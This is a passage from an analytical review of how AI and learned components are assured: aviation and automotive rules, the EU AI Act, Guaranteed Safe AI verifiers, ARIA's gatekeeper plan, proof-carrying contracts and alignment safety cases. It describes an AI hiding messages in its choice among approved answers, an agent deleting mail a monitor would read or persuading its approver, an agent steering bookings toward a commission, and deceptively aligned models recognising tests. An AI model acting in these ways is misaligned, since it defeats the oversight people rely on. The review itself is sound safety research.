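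The draft treats a model and its data processing as one bounded unit, the *machine learning constituent*, with requirements set at the system level. According to the presentation, a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The presentation also states that safety in machine learning means meeting set performance thresholds with some accepted error. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means "within the accepted error rate". A network that fails in one approach in 1,000 could then count as correct if the system's requirements allow that rate. This is close to a probabilistic contract, although the presentation does not use the term.

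#### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA has published its guidance as a series of concept papers. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or cooperates with them. Developers following this guidance have to define the learned part's operational design domain and provide evidence about its data and training as well as its performance.

Proposed Issue 03 followed in June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The comment period ended on 12 August.

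Rulemaking is at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

EASA's September paper suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including what the boundaries of the intended operating domain are, what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and how operators will detect declining performance. A team with contracts and monitors would have many of the answers ready, because a contract states the boundaries as assumptions and the expected performance as a guarantee, and monitoring addresses how to detect a decline.

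The British Military Aviation Authority gives similar advice in a regulatory notice, which does not approve any system (MAA, 2025). It recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training and operate within a defined domain.

### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the car industry's safety standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, not a full international standard. Under the specification, developers derive the AI system's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, define the inputs the system must handle, and build an assurance argument. Carmakers can follow it voluntarily, but doing so does not mean that an authority has approved their system.

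The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the design, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. Their instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. For the braking network, fog would be one such circumstance.

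These duties will now apply later than lawmakers first planned. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave the changes final approval in June. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

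Aircraft and road vehicles are mostly outside this direct route. Instead, the Act amends the existing sector laws so that legislators must take its requirements into account when they write new rules. EASA's 2025 proposal is part of that process. A company selling the braking vehicle as a car would therefore meet most of these requirements through vehicle approval rules rather than the Act's own procedure.

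The rules and drafts for learned components treat the methods in this way:

| Document | Position in October 2026 | Stated assumptions | Contracts and partial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's framework | Guidance and proposed rules | Expected, as operating conditions and limits | Not mentioned in EASA's September paper |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Implied by the constituent's boundary and system-level requirements | Not mentioned in the 2025 presentation |
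| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published; voluntary | Needed for the assurance argument | Not required |
| EU AI Act | In force; high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Required in substance, in the instructions for use | Not mentioned |

### Approvals so far

Regulators have allowed vehicles with learned components, including Waymo's taxis, onto public roads. But there seems to be no public record of an authority approving a learned component based on an assume-guarantee argument or a partial model.

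One possible case is an AI-based system that detects other air traffic. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager said the system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. There is no confirmation that it was certified, and the CAPA report does not describe the safety argument.

Researchers have gone further on paper. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a technical report published by the FAA, sets out a safety argument for a neural-network system at level A, two levels above the limit in the draft standard. It uses three *overarching properties*:

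- *intent*: the defined behaviour is what people want;
- *correctness*: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions;
- *innocuity*: anything in the product beyond the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect.

Intent corresponds to formalisation fidelity, and correctness resembles a guarantee that holds under an assumption. The report also discusses the assumptions the argument needs. The report is research into how an applicant might argue, so it does not show that the FAA would accept the argument.

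### The AI-produced wind turbine foundation

A paper from August 2026 concerns the approval of a structure that AI designed but will not control. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used language models and conventional engineering software to design a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. They report that it needs 8.1% less steel per megawatt than a design by human experts.

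The reviewer was the China Classification Society, which sets technical rules for ships and offshore structures and checks compliance with them. By the researchers' account, they submitted drawings and calculations on stability, strength, motion in waves and mooring. The society's experts asked for clarification in three rounds:

1. the design rationale and basic stability;
2. strength and fatigue life under combined loads;
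3. the mooring system and behaviour in extreme conditions.

The society reviewed the foundation but not the AI system that produced it. After some refinements to the design, the society issued an *approval in principle*, which confirms that the concept meets the relevant rules and can proceed to detailed design. The approval does not replace the detailed design, inspection during construction or final type approval. It applies to the intended use, site conditions and standards fixed at the start, so it depends on stated assumptions, as a contract does.

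Yu and colleagues draw the much broader conclusion that their software's internal score faithfully predicts professional judgement. The software stops searching when a candidate scores at least 85 out of 100 and meets its other conditions. They submitted only their best candidate, which scored 91, and base their conclusion on its approval. One approval cannot establish this, because at 95% confidence it shows only that at least 5% of comparable designs would pass. They also submitted no lower-scoring designs, so we can't tell whether 85 is the right threshold. Steel use and cost make up 55% of the score and fatigue life 15%, although the software checks strength and other limits separately.

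The word "certifiable" in the paper's title therefore means that the design passed a concept-stage review and might later be certified. Zheng and colleagues use the word for a research goal, and list certification over a system's whole life among the problems still to solve. Tan avoids the ambiguity by stating that the wing-spar study makes no claim of certification. An authority calls a product "certified" when it has examined a particular configuration against particular rules and issued a certificate with conditions. The foundation does not yet have that status.

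## How far the method reaches general-purpose AI

The braking network has one task and one output, a distance. A language model working as an *agent* takes instructions in ordinary language and carries them out by calling *tools*, which are programs that send emails, make payments or move a robot. Its guarantee is harder to state because no formula defines "arrange a suitable holiday", and its assumption is harder to bound because the agent may encounter any web page, document or person.

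The agent can also make other components' assumptions false. The braking network cannot cause fog, but an agent with access to a mailbox can delete a message that a monitor was about to read. It might also persuade the person whose approval the safety argument relies on.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of designs called *Guaranteed Safe AI*. In these designs, the AI's output must pass a verifier before it can affect the world. The verifier uses a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the surroundings may respond, and a safety specification, which defines what must not happen.

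This is an assume-guarantee argument. Let M be the traces that the AI's proposed behaviour allows, W the traces in the world model and S the safe traces. The verifier establishes

M ∩ W ⊆ S,

which is the condition for satisfying a contract, with the world model as the assumption. If R is the set of traces that can really occur, the result applies to the real world only when R ⊆ W.

W does not have to be exact. It can correctly place an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value. A larger W makes it easier to believe that R ⊆ W but harder to prove that M ∩ W ⊆ S, because the AI's behaviour has to be safe in more situations.

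Critics object that in open-ended settings no W is both believable and small enough to be useful. They ask how anyone would write a model that covers human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI from exploiting it. They also complain that advocates cite powerful general AI to argue that the proposal matters, but well-understood closed domains to argue that it is feasible. They would find a working demonstration more convincing than further papers.

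In their published reply, the proposal's supporters recommend the approach for domains with solid science behind them, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. They expect wide coverage to come from many narrow systems. AI would help people write the models, which would stay readable enough for people to check.

The reply also argues that a specification can list states to avoid instead of capturing everything people value. One of its examples is a check that a virus cannot infect humans. The check would compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it in. Because the model is cautious, the check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

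A powerful AI might also hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers. For example, if 1,023 delivery schedules would pass the verifier, choosing one or declining to answer could convey 10 bits. The reply suggests proving that only one answer is correct, so that the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

One critic adds that run-time monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection is weak, because the guarantee does not cover traces outside W, and a monitor can detect some of those. The main objection still holds, because the reply only narrows the proposal to domains where a good model is plausible, and does not show that one exists for an assistant with open-ended tasks.

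### ARIA's change of plan

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Ammann directs, set out to demonstrate this kind of design. According to its 2024 thesis, the programme aimed to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a verified *gatekeeper*. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the machine-learning work.

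In its May 2026 thesis, the programme cancelled that part and moved the £18 million to verification tools. It now concentrates on making society more resilient. Ammann's reasons are that AI had advanced faster than the programme expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann does not cite a technical failure, so the cancellation does not show whether the gatekeeper would have worked.

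The new tools should let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and designs. They include a common modelling language, in which a specification could, for example, limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Another tool is a database that can reject new entries that lack a valid proof.

The first applications are in cybersecurity, where there is a precedent. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter. Verifying software this way has taken too much work to scale well, but ARIA is betting that AI can change this. It hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, either before or after its programme ends in late 2027.

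The emphasis has therefore shifted from systems that an AI controls towards systems that an AI produces, though the thesis still allows for controllers with a monitor and a backup.

### Three layers of probabilistic contracts

A plan can break a rule, suit the wrong surroundings or go wrong as a robot carries it out. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single filter can rule out all three, because the information needed for each check arrives at a different time. They give each check its own layer and contract:

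- The *user layer* compares the plan with the instruction, the rules and ethical limits before the agent observes its surroundings.
- The *operational layer* decides whether current conditions are within the system's operational design domain, and how much freedom the agent may have in them.
- The *functional layer* corrects or stops movements while the robot acts.

The user layer's guarantee discharges the operational layer's assumption, whose guarantee in turn discharges the functional layer's.

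In one example, a carer tells a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. The user layer rejects any plan that leaves out the water or takes the robot through a bathroom with its camera on. The operational layer blocks room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps in front of it. When the robot finds that someone has moved the furniture in room 18, it reports back and the user layer makes a new plan.

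The system is safe if all three guarantees hold. If they hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, the union bound gives at least p_U + p_O + p_F − 2, or 97% when each is 99%. The exact value is

p_U × p_(O|U) × p_(F|OU),

where p_(O|U) is the probability that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does, and p_(F|OU) is the probability that the functional guarantee holds when both of the others do. If these two are 99.5%, the result is about 98%.

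Bensalem and colleagues also give a lower bound that takes the union bound and adds the probability of joint failure for each of the three pairs of layers. This formula is wrong when all three layers can fail together. Suppose they all fail together in 1% of runs and never fail otherwise. The system is safe in 99% of runs, but the formula gives 97% + 3 × 1% = 100%. Adding the probabilities for only two of the pairs gives a valid bound. Such shared failures are realistic because one language model may run several layers, and the paper lists them as an open problem.

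The claim that three layers are necessary also depends partly on definitions. One program could make all three checks at different times, but under the paper's definitions that would count as three stages inside a single component.

The bounds rely on probabilities that are difficult to estimate, because the same instruction can lead to different plans, each step depends on the steps before it, and a new model requires new estimates. Even if each whole task were counted as one trial, like each drive in the braking tests, the estimates could become wrong when the mix of tasks changed. The user layer checks that a request comes from an authorised person, but it does not check messages from other agents. Those messages could mislead the agent without containing any forbidden instruction.

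The paper's figures for the robot are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. As indirect support, it cites a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents scored 68.4% for the safety of what they wrote but only 30.4% for the safety of what they did. These results fit the argument that filtering text is not enough, but weak filters could also explain them, and newer models may score differently.

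### Proof-carrying contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to prove that each action respects a contract. A contract is an agreement between two parties, written as conditions that must hold at every moment. The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which carries out a tool call only if the agent supplies a valid proof.

In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. Spending must stay within €2,000, each hotel needs a recorded rating of at least 7, and only the consulate may receive the passport. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee.

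#### What the agent has to prove

Let C be the contract's conditions. Each tool has a model that lists the states the system could pass through during a call, including changes the call does not cause. The agent sees only part of the current state. For every state that matches what it sees and satisfies C, it has to prove that

- the model allows at least one state during the call;
- every state the model allows satisfies C.

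The first requirement rules out vacuous proofs. Under the second, hidden facts and unknown responses count as gaps in a partial model, and the verdict must be "true".

If the agency has already committed €900, a booking passes as long as it cannot cost more than €1,100 including fees. The agent does not need to prove anything about its later plans. Because the world changes while the agent prepares its proof, the proof must also cover a set number of the Airlock's own control steps before the call.

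In the paper's example session, the agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets 5. When it asks again, it gets the same recorded answer. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a false address, and the Airlock blocks that call too. The Airlock doesn't detect the commission or the trick, because it checks only whether the proof is valid. Once the agent proves that the bookings and visa are complete, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family.

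#### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem is that, under seven assumptions, the protection the parties specified holds in the world from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent wants or tries. None of the assumptions requires the agent to behave well.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel example |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through, as in Lean's kernel in July 2026 |
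| The tool models cover everything that can happen | A booking adds a fee that its model leaves out |
| The Airlock's control step starts the contract in an acceptable state and keeps it there | The control step waits too long to end the contract by the deadline |
| The Airlock runs as specified | Someone changes the hotel after the Airlock has checked the proof |
| The records remain true of the world | A hotel cancels a room that the records still show as reserved |
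| The conditions on the records ensure the intended protection | Spending stays within budget on paper, but the budget leaves out a cost the family cares about |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent sends the passport over another connection |

Before they sign, the parties record who is responsible for each assumption. For example, the Airlock's provider is responsible for isolation, and a payment company may be responsible for its own charges. The wording of a record affects how easy it is to keep true. "The hotel confirmed at noon" stays true after a cancellation, but "the room is reserved" does not.

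Formalising requirements accurately is still a problem. The published formula for the goal requires a booked hotel for each night and a granted visa but does not mention location, so, read literally, it would let the agency collect its fee for three hotels in three different countries.

A learned component can also end up back in the trust base. An AI model with a fixed prompt produces the hotel rating, and the contract treats that rating as correct. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that someone could tailor a hotel description to get a good rating.

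They report formalising the framework in Lean 4 and publishing the proofs. They leave practical evaluation to later work, so nobody yet knows how often an agent would find its proofs in time. They recommend measuring completed tasks as well as violations, because an Airlock that refused every call would score perfectly on violations alone.

The authors present the framework as a development of Guaranteed Safe AI. It partly answers the critics, because the world model only has to cover what the contract mentions, such as payments and bookings. The remaining difficulty is that the model must also include every outside change that could affect those things.

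### An assurance stack for physical systems

Zheng and colleagues propose a *Foundation Model Assurance Stack* for vehicles, drones and robots. The foundation model helps interpret the scene and plan, but does not have unconditional control over the machine. Software turns the model's output into a *symbolic world model*, an explicit record of objects, positions and relations that other software can test and reason about.

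This means the conversion needs its own proof. Suppose a drone's camera network correctly places a person 3 m to the left of a landing spot, but the conversion software swaps left and right. The record would have the right format, but every later proof would be about the wrong scene. Zheng and colleagues therefore want developers to show that each conversion preserves positions, timing and uncertainty.

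Foundation models can also help write tests. One tool, TARGET, has a model translate traffic rules into a small formal language. Ordinary software then checks the translation and builds driving scenarios from it. Another tool, SAFE, reconstructs scenarios from accident reports. The failures found in such tests would help engineers decide when a monitor should intervene, though thresholds set this way are based on measurement rather than proof.

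During operation, a monitor triggers a shield or a verified safe controller when needed, as in the Simplex architecture described earlier. The argument depends on the symbolic record being accurate enough for the monitor to detect danger, and on the safe controller still being able to recover the system when it takes over.

The paper is a research agenda. It cites proofs and tests for individual parts, such as the emergency-braking controller, but offers none for the whole stack. Its parts are better established than those of the other two proposals because it addresses machines with physical limits, for which engineers can often define a safe action such as braking or hovering. An agent that negotiates a purchase or advises a patient has no equally obvious fallback.

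### Alignment safety cases

None of these designs establishes whether an agent's words will harm the reader. A proof-carrying contract can limit who receives a message, but a human or AI expert would have to judge whether the message is misleading. The developer of a general assistant therefore also has to make an assurance argument about the model itself.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term *alignment safety cases* for the approach that developers of the most capable models have adopted. Some of these cases concern the model's dispositions and might argue, for example, that it is not *deceptively aligned*, which would mean behaving well in tests while pursuing other aims. Others argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that safeguards would contain it even if it tried to cause harm. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their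 safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published outlines and templates.

Unlike a proof-carrying contract, which works for any agent, a case about dispositions relies mainly on the assumption that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. This assumption is hard to support if a deceptive model can recognise the tests. If an honest model would pass with probability 0.99 and such a deceptive model would pass with probability 0.98, a pass is only 1.01 times as likely from the honest one. By the measure of evidence described earlier, a pass therefore gives the developer almost no evidence that the model is honest.

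The three critics, who work in safety assurance at the University of York, object that these cases mostly justify a release after the model is finished. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. Engineers argue that an aircraft is safe by pointing to the design decisions that reduced the danger. Tests, such as bird strikes on propellers, are one step among many and are not enough on their own. For a language model, similar decisions could include changing the training data or method to limit its knowledge of dangerous weapons.

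Feakins and colleagues add that developers cite the record of safety cases in fields such as nuclear power and aviation to justify using them. That record is relevant only if developers also adopt the methods behind it. In one published template, test evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. The critics also object to a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because decisions at different stages affect each other.

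The criticism of scope is convincing, although the critics acknowledge that some of the work they review briefly mentions the whole life cycle. Making early decisions count as evidence would be harder. An aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker spar changes the stress in a wing. AI developers can record why they chose a training method, but they cannot yet calculate how it will change a model's aims.
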